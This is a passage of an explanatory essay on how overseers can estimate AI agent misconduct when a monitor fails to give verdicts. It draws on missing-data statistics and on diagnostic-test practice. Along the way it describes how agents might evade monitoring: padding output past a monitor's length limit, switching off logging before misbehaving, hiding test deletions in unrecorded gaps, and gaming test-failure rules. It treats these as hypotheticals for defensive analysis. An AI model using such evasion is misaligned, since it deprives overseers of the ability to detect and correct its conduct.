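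Among segments of the same length, however, the ratio is exactly 1. An overseer who knows only that a verdict is missing is right to double the odds, but one who has already given long segments a higher prior would count length twice by also doubling the odds for the missing verdict.

In the SMART data, for example, women with a failed test were more likely to have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, with an odds ratio of 2.6. When Norton and colleagues adjusted for weight, existing high blood pressure and stage of pregnancy, the ratio fell to 1.4. Heavier women are more likely to have both a failed test and pre-eclampsia. For trisomy, adjusting for age and stage of pregnancy lowered the ratio only from 2.4 to 2.1.

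Adjustment can also go too far. When Revello and colleagues added two placental hormones to their model of the fetal share, trisomies 18 and 13 no longer made a significant contribution. These trisomies reduce fetal DNA by making the placenta smaller, and low levels of the hormones reflect that smaller placenta. Adjusting for the hormones therefore removes the effect that makes a failed test informative. Segment length is like the mother's weight, an innocent cause, if the task was long. It is like the hormones if the agent padded its output to defeat the monitor, because the length is then a step in the misconduct.

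### Repeated failures

If a segment fails twice, applying the ratio twice is valid only if the two failures are independent once the segment's true status is known, and they usually aren't. At a ratio of 2.3, applying it twice would multiply the odds by about 5.

In the SMART study, the first sample failed in 3.3% of pregnancies without a trisomy. After a failure, 423 women in this group gave a second sample, and 110 of those samples (26%) failed too. The causes of failure persist from one sample to the next. The average body mass index was 26.2 for women whose first test worked, 31.3 for those whose first test failed and 34.3 for those whose second test also failed.

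A second failure should multiply the odds of misconduct by the probability of failing again after a first failure if there was misconduct, divided by the same probability if there was none. Two of the four trisomy pregnancies with a second sample failed again, so the multiplier would be 50% over 26%, or 1.9, but four cases are too few to rely on. The paper's adjusted odds ratio after two failures is 2.6 (0.6 to 10.8) in the abstract and 1.8 (0.4 to 7.3) in the results. Neither figure shows that a second failure raises the risk of trisomy beyond what the first one did.

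An AI monitor's repeated failures to judge a segment can be completely dependent on one another. If the segment exceeds the monitor's length limit, every attempt will fail, so ten failures provide no more evidence than one. Sonnet's paired refusals in the COVID-19 task were almost this dependent.

### A monitor whose abstentions meant little

We also can't assume which way a missing verdict shifts the odds. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a simple rule-based monitor on agents that answer questions by calling tools, such as a calendar or a weather service. The monitor abstains and withholds the agent's answer after two failed tool calls, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Each task was also run without the monitor, which gave some indication of whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

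With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor cut the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8% by abstaining on a third of all tasks. Random abstention at that rate would have cut the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from withholding wrong answers more often than correct ones.

The monitor's two triggers for abstaining had opposite implications. When it abstained because of failed calls, the unmonitored answer was wrong 85% of the time, compared with 56% across all tasks, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. When it abstained because of an unsupported number, the answer was wrong only 24% of the time, a ratio of about 0.25. These abstentions were evidence that the answer was right, partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

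Those figures depend on a crude text-matching score. Gurram re-scored the runs with a stricter program that checks the tool calls and the answer against the correct tool output. On the 475 tasks it could check, the unmonitored agent was wrong on 331 and right on 144. The monitor had abstained on 100 of the wrong ones (30%) and 86 of the right ones (60%), a ratio of 0.5. If those 186 abstentions had been random, about 130 would have fallen on wrong answers. Some of this is noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of labels. But noise alone would tend to pull the ratio towards 1, not past it.

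Gurram withdrew the more favourable claims that earlier versions of the paper had made for the monitor. On three other agents, all open-weight models, the monitor's abstentions were no more accurate than random ones. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the answers that got through were right 29.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% without the monitor.

Even the useful trigger depended on the software around the agent. The original instructions didn't say what inputs each tool expected, so agents made many malformed calls. Adding that information eliminated most of them. The failed-call trigger then fired on 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention.

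One of Gurram's experiments measured the two rates that the rule requires, though it concerned wrong answers rather than misconduct and used an old model, GPT-4o-mini. It could measure both rates because Gurram planted the faults, replacing one input in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The failed-call trigger fired on 3.2% of the 374 runs with a planted fault and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The ratio is about 0.9, which is indistinguishable from 1. The altered calls ran normally, so they produced no failure for the trigger to detect.

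## What missing-data statistics can and cannot recover

Without planted faults like Gurram's, a company usually can't calculate from its agents' ordinary output how much a missing verdict should change the odds of a fault. Its log is incomplete, and statisticians have studied incomplete records for half a century. They can remove some of the resulting errors completely. For others, they can only work out how large the error might be and which assumption its size depends on.

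### Three ways for a verdict to go missing

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three mechanisms, a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). For each segment, let Y be 1 if it contains misconduct and 0 otherwise. Let X be the facts recorded about every segment, such as its length and the tools the agent used. Let R be 1 if the monitor returned a verdict and 0 otherwise. The mechanisms differ in what the probability of a missing verdict depends on.

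- Missing completely at random: P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0). Every segment has the same chance of going unjudged. An example is a server that drops one request in 25, whatever the request contains.
- Missing at random: P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X). The chance depends on recorded facts, but among segments with the same recorded facts, misconduct and innocent work go unjudged equally often. An example is a monitor that fails more often on long segments, whatever the agent did in them.
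- Missing not at random: P(R = 0 | X, Y) still depends on Y when X is held fixed. An example is a monitor that refuses to read a real break-in but will read an authorised security test of the same length that used the same tools. Another is an agent that switches off the logging before it misbehaves.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because the gaps can follow a strict pattern as long as the recorded facts explain it. An analyst can then correct for the gaps. Rubin showed that a Bayesian or likelihood-based analysis may ignore the process that caused the gaps if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from the ones being estimated.

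In the earlier example of 100,000 segments, the monitor failed more often on long segments, and the true rate of misconduct was 0.25%. The monitor judges 96,000 segments and finds 230 cases, or 0.24%, which is slightly too low because long segments contain more misconduct and more of them are missing. An analyst who separates the two lengths finds a rate of 0.75% among judged long segments (132 of 17,600) and 0.125% among judged short ones (98 of 78,400). Applying those rates to all 20,000 long segments and all 80,000 short ones gives 150 and 100 cases, or exactly the true rate of 0.25% overall.

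Adjusting for every fact in the log can backfire. Data are missing at random only relative to a chosen set of variables, and *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a variable to the set can make the assumption false.

Suppose half of all runs involve a hard task and, independently, half take place while the servers are busy. Agents misbehave only on hard tasks. The monitor times out on half of the runs made while the servers are busy and on no others, so missing verdicts are independent of misconduct, and the misconduct rate among judged runs matches the rate among all runs. Suppose the log also records whether each run was slow, and a run is slow if the task was hard or the servers were busy. An analyst who adjusts for slowness will get an estimate one-eighth higher than the true rate. Three quarters of the judged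 slow runs involve a hard task, compared with half of the unjudged slow runs, because every unjudged run took place while the servers were busy and would have been slow whatever the task.

Mathur and colleagues' remedy is to choose the extra variables by thinking about causes. If any set of them makes the data missing at random, then, apart from some special cases, it is enough to use the fully recorded variables that affect either the quantity of interest or whether it is missing. Task difficulty would qualify if the log recorded it, but slowness wouldn't. In their example, a Stockholm health survey, income was a variable to leave out, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

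### Why the log can't show which mechanism is at work

In the invented week of 10,000 segments, the log shows 24 cases of misconduct, 9,576 innocent segments and 400 with no verdict. The 400 might contain one case, which is about the rate among the other 9,600, or they might contain 76. The log would be identical either way, so any statistical test run on it would give the same result.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general. They write the probability of the complete data as a product of three factors:

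P(observed values, missing values, gaps) = P(gaps) × P(observed values | gaps) × P(missing values | observed values, gaps)

In the invented week, these factors correspond to the 4% of segments without a verdict, the 0.25% rate of misconduct among judged segments, and the unknown rate among the 400 unjudged segments. How well a model fits the log depends only on the first two, P(gaps) and P(observed values | gaps). The third drops out because the probabilities of all the possible missing values add up to 1. An analyst can therefore take any model in which values are missing not at random, keep the first two factors, and replace the third with the distribution the missing values would have if they were missing at random. The new model fits the log equally well but may give a very different rate of misconduct.

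*Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) reanalyses a survey of 2,074 people taken about a month before Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia. The survey asked whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend the vote, since staying at home would count as a no. Of the 2,074, 1,439 said yes to both questions. Another 439 skipped at least one question and said no to neither, so the share who would attend and vote yes could be anywhere from 69.4% to 90.5%.

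Five models fitted the observed answers perfectly but gave different estimates of the yes vote, which was actually 88.5%. Four of them let the chance of skipping a question depend on the unseen answer, each in a different way, and gave estimates of 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. The fifth assumed the answers were missing at random and gave 89.2%. The closest estimate from any model Verbeke and colleagues list was 88.4%, and that model fitted the observed answers badly, so the quality of the fit did not show which estimate was most accurate.

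Dropping everyone with an incomplete answer gave 92.8%, which is above the highest possible value. That method discards people who said no to one question and skipped the other, although their effective vote was already clear.

The statisticians who first analysed the survey concluded from the result that "missing at random" is a plausible assumption for surveys of this kind. That one success with people who skipped a survey question is weak support for assuming the same of a monitor that refuses to read attack code.

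Tests can still rule out some explanations for why verdicts are missing. If unjudged segments are longer than judged ones, for instance, the verdicts are not missing completely at random. *Nicotine Dependence and Quit Self-Confidence in a Smoking Cessation Program*, a study of Japanese workers, used a standard test of this kind and rejected "missing completely at random" (p < 0.001). The test could not distinguish outcomes missing at random from outcomes missing not at random.

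Data can also contradict a model that is restrictive enough. When two yes-or-no variables both have missing values, the observed data supply eight independent numbers. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes models of data missing not at random that have only seven parameters, so some observed data will be incompatible with them. If such a model fails its test, the analyst learns that the model is wrong, but not which mechanism caused the missing values.

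### Bounds, adjustments and tipping points

One approach is to calculate the rate of misconduct at both extremes. If none of the 400 segments without verdicts contains misconduct, the rate is 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%. If all of them do, it is 424 in 10,000, or 4.24%. The economist Charles Manski developed this method of worst-case bounds, which requires no assumption about why verdicts are missing.

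The distance between the bounds always equals the unjudged share, here four percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow it, so a company that monitored ten million segments and left 4% unjudged would have bounds just as far apart. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) give the width as (M − 1) times the missing share for outcomes on a scale from 1 to M, such as customer ratings. They also point out that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without adding an assumption or more information.

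An upper bound of 4.24% is 17 times the rate among judged segments, and few people would believe it. Analysts can explore the values in between with delta adjustment. They assume that the unjudged segments differ from the judged ones by a set amount, called delta, and recalculate the rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, delta is usually added to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

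Among the judged segments, the odds of misconduct are 24 to 9,576, or 1 to 399. If the odds are five times higher among the unjudged segments, those odds are 5 to 399, which is a probability of 5/404, or 1.24%. The 400 unjudged segments should contain about five cases. Adding these to the 24 known cases gives about 29 in 10,000 segments, or 0.29%. The table repeats the calculation for other factors.

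| Odds of misconduct, unjudged relative to judged | Expected cases among the 400 | Overall rate | Share of all misconduct that is unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.26% | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.29% | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.34% | 29% |
| 50 | 45 | 0.69% | 65% |
| 94 | 76 | 1.00% | 76% |
| Unlimited | 400 | 4.24% | 94% |

A factor of 1 gives the same rate as dropping the unjudged segments. The factor isn't quite the likelihood ratio from the previous section, because it compares unjudged segments with judged ones, whereas the likelihood ratio compares guilty segments with innocent ones. The two are close when most misconduct gets a verdict but diverge when most of it doesn't. For example, a factor of 94 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 23.

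Tipping-point analysis works backwards from a decision. Suppose the company will suspend an agent if its misconduct rate reaches 1%. That would take 100 cases, so 76 of the 400 unjudged segments (19%) would have to be misconduct. The company can then ask whether that is believable. Ordinary time-outs are not a believable explanation, because the monitor would have to time out on three quarters of all misconduct and only about 3% of innocent work. The figure becomes believable if the misconduct itself causes the gaps, as damaged Y chromosomes did in the prenatal tests.

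The answer also depends on which factors an analyst is willing to consider. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, recommend choosing a plausible range, ideally before looking at the data. If the conclusion is the same across the whole range, it is robust. Without a range chosen in advance, someone who wants to keep the agent running could see that the tipping point is 94 and then declare 94 implausible.

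### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

Delta adjustment is a simple pattern-mixture model. Models of this type split the joint probability of misconduct and missing verdicts as follows:

P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R)

The analyst models judged and unjudged segments separately, then combines the results, weighting each group by its number of segments. This requires an explicit assumption about the rate of misconduct among the unjudged segments, P(Y = 1 | R = 0), which the existing verdicts cannot test. A company can learn that rate only by getting verdicts on some of those segments, for example by having people re-examine a random sample.

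A selection model splits the same probability the other way:

P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y)

Here the analyst describes how common misconduct is and how the chance of a verdict depends on whether misconduct occurred. If the monitor leaves a share m of all misconduct unjudged, the 24 known cases are the remaining 1 − m, so the total is 24 / (1 − m). If m is 40%, there are 40 cases, and 16 of them are among the 400 the monitor left unjudged.

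The log doesn't contain m, but testers can estimate it by running seeded transcripts, whose true status they know, through the pipeline. The estimate assumes that seeded misconduct goes unjudged as often as real misconduct. This assumption is also untestable, but it is easier to argue about than the one it replaces. It would fail if real misconduct were longer, stranger or better hidden than what the testers wrote.

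Analysts who try to estimate the selection effect from the incomplete data alone have to assume a mathematical form for the model. The best-known version, by the economist James Heckman, assumes that the unexplained variation in the outcome and in the chance of observing it follow a joint normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and analysts would need the missing values to detect the error.

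In *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, Jackson, Mason and colleagues (2012) tried to estimate how non-response depended on the missing outcome in iQuit, an internet-based trial of advice on stopping smoking. Of the 1,758 participants, 1,036 (59%) never reported whether they had stopped. The researchers fitted a selection model in which the chance of a reply depended on ten recorded characteristics and on whether the person had stopped. They estimated the effect of stopping on the log-odds of a reply at 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4 to 8.5. The low end of that interval implies that nearly all the non-responders had stopped smoking, and the high end implies that almost none had. Even this imprecise estimate depended on assuming that the ten characteristics and the outcome acted additively, with no interactions.

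Jackson and colleagues had more success with extra data on how hard each person was to reach. The trial's staff had telephoned each participant up to ten times and, where possible, emailed those they couldn't reach by phone. The researchers modelled the chance that each attempt would succeed, assuming that people who answer only after many attempts resemble those who never answer. This shrank the standard error of the effect from 3.5 to 0.2. They estimated from the model that about 17% of the non-responders had stopped smoking (14% to 19% when they varied the effect by two standard errors), compared with 22% of the responders.

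The email replies are a reason for caution, because 37 of the 83 people who answered by email (45%) had stopped smoking, compared with 125 of the 639 who answered by telephone (20%). The model assumes that stopping has the same effect on the chance of a reply at every attempt, and the difference suggests that it may not. If the people nobody reached were more like the email group, more than 19% of them had stopped.

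A monitor's log could hold similar data if it recorded every retry. If misconduct were more common among segments judged on the second or third attempt than among those judged on the first, there would be reason to expect an even higher rate among segments that never got a verdict. This inference wouldn't work for segments that exceed the monitor's length limit.

### Using a second measurement

The worst-case bounds use only the fact that the 400 segments have no verdict. More information is often available. For example, there may still be a record of which files changed during a segment that the monitor refused to read.

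Chen and colleagues show how to use a language model's measurements to handle missing data, even if the measurements are inaccurate. In their main application, customers rate a service, and whether they leave a rating depends on what the rating would be. A language model reads every conversation, rated or not, and produces a measurement F, such as whether the problem was solved. F is a "weak shadow variable" if, among cases with the same true outcome (here, the rating) and the same recorded facts, it is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. It is called "weak" because, unlike in earlier methods, F doesn't have to be informative enough to determine the answer uniquely.

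In the invented week, suppose a simple program checks which files changed during each segment and raises an alert if the agent altered any tests. It raises an alert on 18 of the 24 known cases of misconduct (75%), on 479 of the 9,576 innocent segments (5%), and on 34 of the 400 unjudged segments. Under the condition, the 75% and the 5% also apply to the unjudged segments. If m of them contain misconduct, then

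0.75m + 0.05(400 − m) = 34

and m is 20. The overall rate is 44 in 10,000, or 0.44%. Nearly all of the program's alerts on judged segments are false, yet it has reduced a range of four percentage points to a single figure. The figure isn't precise, because chance variation in the number of alerts could by itself move m by about 13 in either direction. For an outcome with more than two values, such as a five-point rating, a yes-or-no measurement will usually give a narrower range but not a single figure.

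The condition cannot be tested, and a modest violation can undo the result. Suppose the monitor is more likely to fail on segments with altered tests even when the agent had permission to change them. The program might then raise alerts on 8.5% of innocent unjudged segments instead of 5%, which would account for all 34 alerts without any misconduct. Chen and colleagues allow for such violations by having the analyst choose a factor by which the odds of a missing outcome may vary with F among cases with the same true outcome. The bounds widen as the factor grows, and in this example a factor of 1.7 is enough to bring the lower bound back to 0.24%.

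They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, all rated from 1 to 5 by human annotators. Language models playing customers determined how likely each rating was to be missing. The second measurement narrowed the average range by 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The middle of the range was off by an average of 0.06 points, about 41% less than the error of classical methods for data missing not at random. But they simulated the gaps, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works when the condition roughly holds than that the condition holds for real gaps.

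In the experiment, the measurements that worked best came from narrow, factual questions asked from the viewpoint of a neutral auditor. Giving the language model a description of the customer could make F better at predicting the rating, but also better at predicting who would reply, which violates the condition. A second language model that reads the same transcript as the monitor could have a similar problem, because text that makes the monitor refuse might also affect the second model's score. A record of file changes kept by the operating system looks safer, provided the agent can't alter it.

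### Filling a gap from the steps around it

If a gap covers only part of a transcript, the steps before and after it are evidence of what happened during the gap. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller et al., 2011) describes a method for monitoring computer programs only some of the time, to save computing power. The method treats the program as moving between hidden states with known probabilities, and calculates how likely the whole run, including the unwatched parts, is to have obeyed a given rule.

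The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose one step is missing from a transcript, and a test was failing before the gap but all the tests pass after it. Complete transcripts show that an agent with a failing test edits the code 90% of the time, deletes the test 2% of the time and does something else 8% of the time. They also show that all the tests pass after 30% of edits, after every deletion and never after anything else. The probability of an edit followed by a pass is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, and the probability of a deletion followed by a pass is 0.02. The chance that the missing step was a deletion is therefore 0.02 / (0.27 + 0.02), or about 7%, more than three times the 2% estimate that ignores the passing tests.

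This calculation assumes that the missing step is an ordinary step that happened to go unrecorded. That is reasonable if the overseer's software stopped recording at random, but not if the agent chooses where the gap falls. Suppose 1% of edits go unrecorded by accident, but the agent hides half of its deletions, and the true rate of deletion is still 2%. Multiplying each probability by the chance of a gap gives 0.0027 for an edit and 0.01 for a deletion, so the chance that the missing step was a deletion is 79% rather than 7%.

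The method would fail if an agent hid every deletion. The complete transcripts would contain no deletions, so the analyst would set the probability of a deletion at zero, and the calculation would give each gap a zero chance of containing one. The other methods in this section have a related weakness because they assume the pattern of gaps is fixed, while an agent might change it in response to the rule for handling unjudged output.

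### Counting every missing result as a failure

Researchers who test ways to stop smoking have long had a rule that anyone whose outcome is missing counts as a smoker. The Russell Standard, a set of outcome criteria for these trials, requires it. Jackson and colleagues estimated in 2014, from an informal review, that about 80% of published trials followed the rule.

Defenders of the rule argue that people who succeed are keen to tell the staff who treated them, while people who fail are embarrassed. There was some evidence for this from a hospital-based trial, in which researchers telephoned participants who had missed their appointments and reported that all of them had gone back to smoking. However, the 2012 iQuit paper by Jackson and colleagues notes that only fifty people in that trial had missing outcomes, and that an internet trial may well be different. The rule also prevents a clinic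 from improving its reported success rate by losing touch with patients who kept smoking.

In iQuit, the rule would have badly underestimated the success rate. Counting all 1,036 non-responders as smokers gives a rate of 162 in 1,758, or 9%. If 17% of the non-responders had stopped smoking, the rate was about 19%. The rule also treats a guess as a known fact, so the calculated margin of error can be much too small.

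Counting people with missing outcomes as smokers can exaggerate a treatment's benefit when a trial compares two groups, as trials usually do. Researchers often call this rule conservative because it gives the lowest possible success rate. Jackson and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 28% of the control group and 18% of the treatment group had missing outcomes. If the outcomes were missing at random, the odds of smoking in the treatment group were 0.72 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.18). Counting the missing as smokers lowered the ratio to 0.62 (0.38 to 1.01), which made the treatment look better, because it added proportionally more smokers to the control group.

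A company that counted unjudged segments as misconduct would have the same problem when comparing agents. Suppose two agents both misbehave in 0.25% of segments, and the monitor cannot judge 1% of one agent's segments and 6% of the other's, for innocent reasons. The company would calculate misconduct rates of about 1.2% and 6.2%. The second agent would appear to misbehave about five times as often, perhaps only because it writes longer segments.

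The rule is also a much worse estimate for monitors than for smokers. In iQuit, 78% of the people who replied had not stopped smoking, so assuming that a non-responder had not stopped was probably right about five times in six. Only one in 400 judged segments contains misconduct. Unless the monitor fails to judge misconduct far more often than it fails to judge innocent work, assuming that an unjudged segment contains misconduct would be wrong nearly every time. A company might still have good reason to hold back unjudged output as a precaution, even if it doesn't believe the output contains misconduct.

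Smoking researchers have mostly kept the rule that non-responders count as smokers and supplemented it with other methods. *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department* still uses the rule. The protocol in *Comparison of an automated smartphone-based smoking cessation intervention versus standard quitline-delivered treatment* uses it for the main result, but adds pattern-mixture models, selection models and multiple imputation because the rule causes problems when dropout differs between groups. In multiple imputation, the analyst fills each gap several times with values drawn from a model, analyses each completed dataset, and combines the results so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty about the missing values. *A general method for elicitation, imputation, and sensitivity analysis* extends this to data missing not at random, so that non-responders can have a lower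 success rate without all counting as failures.

These additions don't always lead to a firm conclusion. *Evaluating the Impact of a Game (Inner Dragon) on User Engagement* reports a trial of a game within a stop-smoking app. Its pattern-mixture model gave results ranging from no difference between the groups to less success among people who had the game, depending on the assumption about missing outcomes. By contrast, in the trial with 28% and 18% missing, Jackson and colleagues let the odds of smoking differ by a factor of two between people with missing and known outcomes, and the odds ratio stayed between 0.59 and 0.79. They advise trial staff to record why each outcome is missing, because "missing at random" may be entirely plausible for someone who has moved house.

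## How clinical and forensic laboratories count inconclusive results

The reason for a missing outcome also matters when researchers measure a test's accuracy. They run the test on people whose condition they know from a better test, and some of those people get no usable result. The researchers can drop those people, count them as failures of the test or report them separately, and the choice can change the published accuracy by tens of percentage points. Medical researchers have agreed on a rule for reporting such results, but most studies don't follow it. Forensic scientists still disagree about whether an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made a mistake.

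### Kinds of inconclusive result

Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles and found little agreement on terms. The most common scheme goes back to a 1987 paper by Simel and colleagues. The table lists that scheme's classes, along with results that are missing altogether, and matches each to a kind of missing AI verdict.

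| Class | Meaning | Medical example | Missing AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody recorded a result | A patient refuses the test | A segment that nobody logged or sent to the monitor |
| Uninterpretable | The test ran but did not meet the minimum standard for a result | Skin bacteria contaminate a urine culture | A refusal, or a reply that the program can't read |
| Intermediate | The likelihood ratio lies between those of a negative and a positive result | A hormone level between the cut-offs for a healthy and a failing heart | A suspicion score between the thresholds for clearing and flagging |
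| Indeterminate | The likelihood ratio is about 1 | A blood level equally common in sick and healthy people | A "cannot tell" equally common on misconduct and innocent work |

Stahlmann and colleagues treat indeterminate results as a special case of intermediate ones. Deciding whether a monitor's "cannot tell" points to misconduct or innocent work requires counting how often the monitor gives that answer on known examples of each, because the answer alone doesn't show which it is.

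Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, make a simpler distinction between valid and invalid inconclusive results. A valid one comes from a test that worked, so repeating the test should give the same result. An invalid one comes from a test that failed or was never recorded, and a repeat may well succeed. A company should therefore rerun the monitor on segments where it timed out, but rerunning the same monitor on segments where it returned "cannot tell" will mostly waste money.

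Refusals fit this scheme badly. They count as invalid because the monitor returned no reading of the segment, yet repeating the request rarely helps, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's paired refusals showed. Shinkins and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where ultrasound can't show a patient's appendix because it lies behind the bowel. The remedy is a different test, since ultrasound doesn't suit that patient.

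An uninterpretable result can also be evidence of disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of physical tests for ankle injuries, counted patients as injured if they had too much pain or swelling to be tested properly, because a clinician would suspect an injury in such patients anyway.

In a 1986 paper summarised by Stahlmann and colleagues, Begg and colleagues described three ways uninterpretable results can relate to the disease and to the result the test would otherwise have given. These patterns carry over to monitors as follows.

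- Uninterpretable at random: the monitor fails equally often on misconduct and innocent work.
- Dependent on the condition alone: the monitor fails more often on misconduct, but it fails equally often on the misconduct it would have flagged and the misconduct it would have cleared.
- Dependent on the condition and correlated with the underlying result: the monitor fails mainly on misconduct that it would have cleared if it had answered.

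Suppose a monitor would flag 80 of 100 segments containing misconduct and clear the other 20 if it always gave a verdict, but it gives no verdict on 20 of the 100. If the chance of failure depends only on whether a segment contains misconduct, about 16 of those 20 would have been flags. The monitor then flags about 64 of the 80 segments it judges, which is still 80%. If it instead fails on exactly the 20 segments it would have cleared, it flags all 80 that it judges, and its detection rate appears to be 100%.

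When the chance of a missing verdict depends only on whether a segment contains misconduct, verdicts are missing not at random, so the rate of misconduct among judged segments is misleading. The detection rate among judged misconduct is still correct. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the gaps distort the specific figure they are calculating.

### Six cells instead of four

Researchers usually report a test's accuracy in a table with four cells, for positive and negative results in people with and without the disease. Simel and colleagues proposed adding a row for inconclusive results, making six cells. Shinkins and colleagues would put only valid inconclusive results in that row and list the invalid ones separately, with their causes and the patients' true condition. They illustrate the table with a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer.

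| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

If the researchers had dropped the 111 inconclusive scans, the test would have looked highly accurate. Its sensitivity, the share of people with cancer who test positive, would have been 94%. Its specificity, the share of people without cancer who test negative, would have rounded to 100%. Two other figures would have shown readers the effect of the inconclusive scans. The test yield, the share of results that were either positive or negative, was 85%, and only 84% of all results were both conclusive and correct. Shinkins and colleagues doubt that reporting such figures is enough, because readers tend to look only at sensitivity and specificity.

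An inconclusive scan was evidence against cancer, occurring in 6.8% of people with cancer and 16.9% of people without, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Even so, Shinkins and colleagues would count these scans as positive if CT urography replaced the usual flexible-camera examination. Nine per cent of the patients with inconclusive scans had cancer, and doctors would still have to examine all of them with a rigid camera. This count gives a specificity of 83% and lowers the share of positive results that are correct from 99% to 58%. Whether to count an inconclusive scan as positive or negative therefore depends on what happens to the patient afterwards.

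### A monitor tested on seeded transcripts

The same table works for an AI monitor. Suppose testers run the monitor on 1,200 seeded transcripts, 200 with misconduct ("bad") and 1,000 without ("good").

| Monitor's verdict | Bad (200) | Good (1,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 20 | 0.75 / 0.02 = 37.5 |
| Unjudged | 30 | 40 | 0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75 |
| Cleared | 20 | 940 | 0.10 / 0.94 = 0.11 |

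The detection rate depends on how the testers count the 30 unjudged bad transcripts, and the false-alarm rate depends on how they count the 40 unjudged good ones.

| Treatment of unjudged transcripts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 150 / 170 = 88.2% | 20 / 960 = 2.1% |
| Counted as cleared | 150 / 200 = 75% | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Counted as flagged | 180 / 200 = 90% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
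| Counted against the monitor | 150 / 200 = 75% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |

The last row is the intention-to-diagnose rule. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes it as a conservative approach that counts an inconclusive result as negative if the patient has the disease and positive if the patient does not. A test therefore can't improve its score by giving no answer.

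Schuetz and colleagues applied the rule to CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) reports that they looked at 120 studies, of which 109 had scans that gave no result, but only 26 reported enough detail to fill in a six-cell table.

Pavlou and colleagues report the resulting accuracy as an area under the curve, the chance that a test ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. It was 0.93 under intention-to-diagnose, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 when the analysts dropped the unreadable scans or counted them all as positive or all as negative. At 0.93, the test ranks seven pairs in a hundred wrongly, compared with one in a hundred at 0.99.

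The rule probably makes tests look worse than they are. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same 26 studies with a statistical model that accounts for the unreadable scans, and its estimates were close to those from dropping the scans. This agreement only modestly supports dropping them, because models of this kind usually assume that results are missing at random, and dropping them does little harm under that assumption.

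For a monitor, intention-to-diagnose is useful as a lower limit on performance, but it doesn't correspond to any single policy. A company that never opens unjudged segments has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If it sends them all to reviewers, the rates are 90% and 6%. The 88.2% applies to neither policy, but a team will publish it if its software silently discards failed runs.

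The monitor gave a verdict on 1,130 of the 1,200 test transcripts, a yield of 94.2%. That figure depends on the testers' decision to include one bad transcript for every five good ones, because the monitor gave a verdict on 85% of the bad transcripts and 96% of the good ones. If only one segment in 400 contained misconduct, the yield would be 96.0%. Testers should therefore report separate yields for bad and good transcripts.

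The chance that an unjudged segment contains misconduct also depends on how common misconduct is. Of the 70 unjudged seeded transcripts, 30 (43%) are bad, but if the prior is 1 in 400, a likelihood ratio of 3.75 puts the chance at 0.9%. In the invented week of 10,000 segments, the 24 known cases would be 85% of all misconduct, leaving about four more among the 400 unjudged segments.

### Whether seeded transcripts resemble real ones

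The ratio of 3.75 is an estimate from one set of 30 transcripts and another of 40, and its 95% interval for sampling error is about 2.4 to 5.9. A larger test would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't correct an error caused by unrealistic transcripts.

Medical studies can overstate a test's performance when they recruit sick and healthy people separately, which is called a case-control design. The sick people tend to be very sick and the healthy ones very healthy, so they are easy to tell apart. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which such designs overstated diagnostic performance about threefold. They add that developers of medical AI often start with this design because it is convenient.

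Testers who write bad and good transcripts separately are using a case-control design. The 15% would be too high if they wrote blatant misconduct, such as a break-in with obvious attack code, that the monitor refuses to read more often than real misconduct. It would be too low if they instead wrote short, tidy examples that always fit the length limit. The good transcripts can also be unrealistic, for instance if they include no authorised security work.

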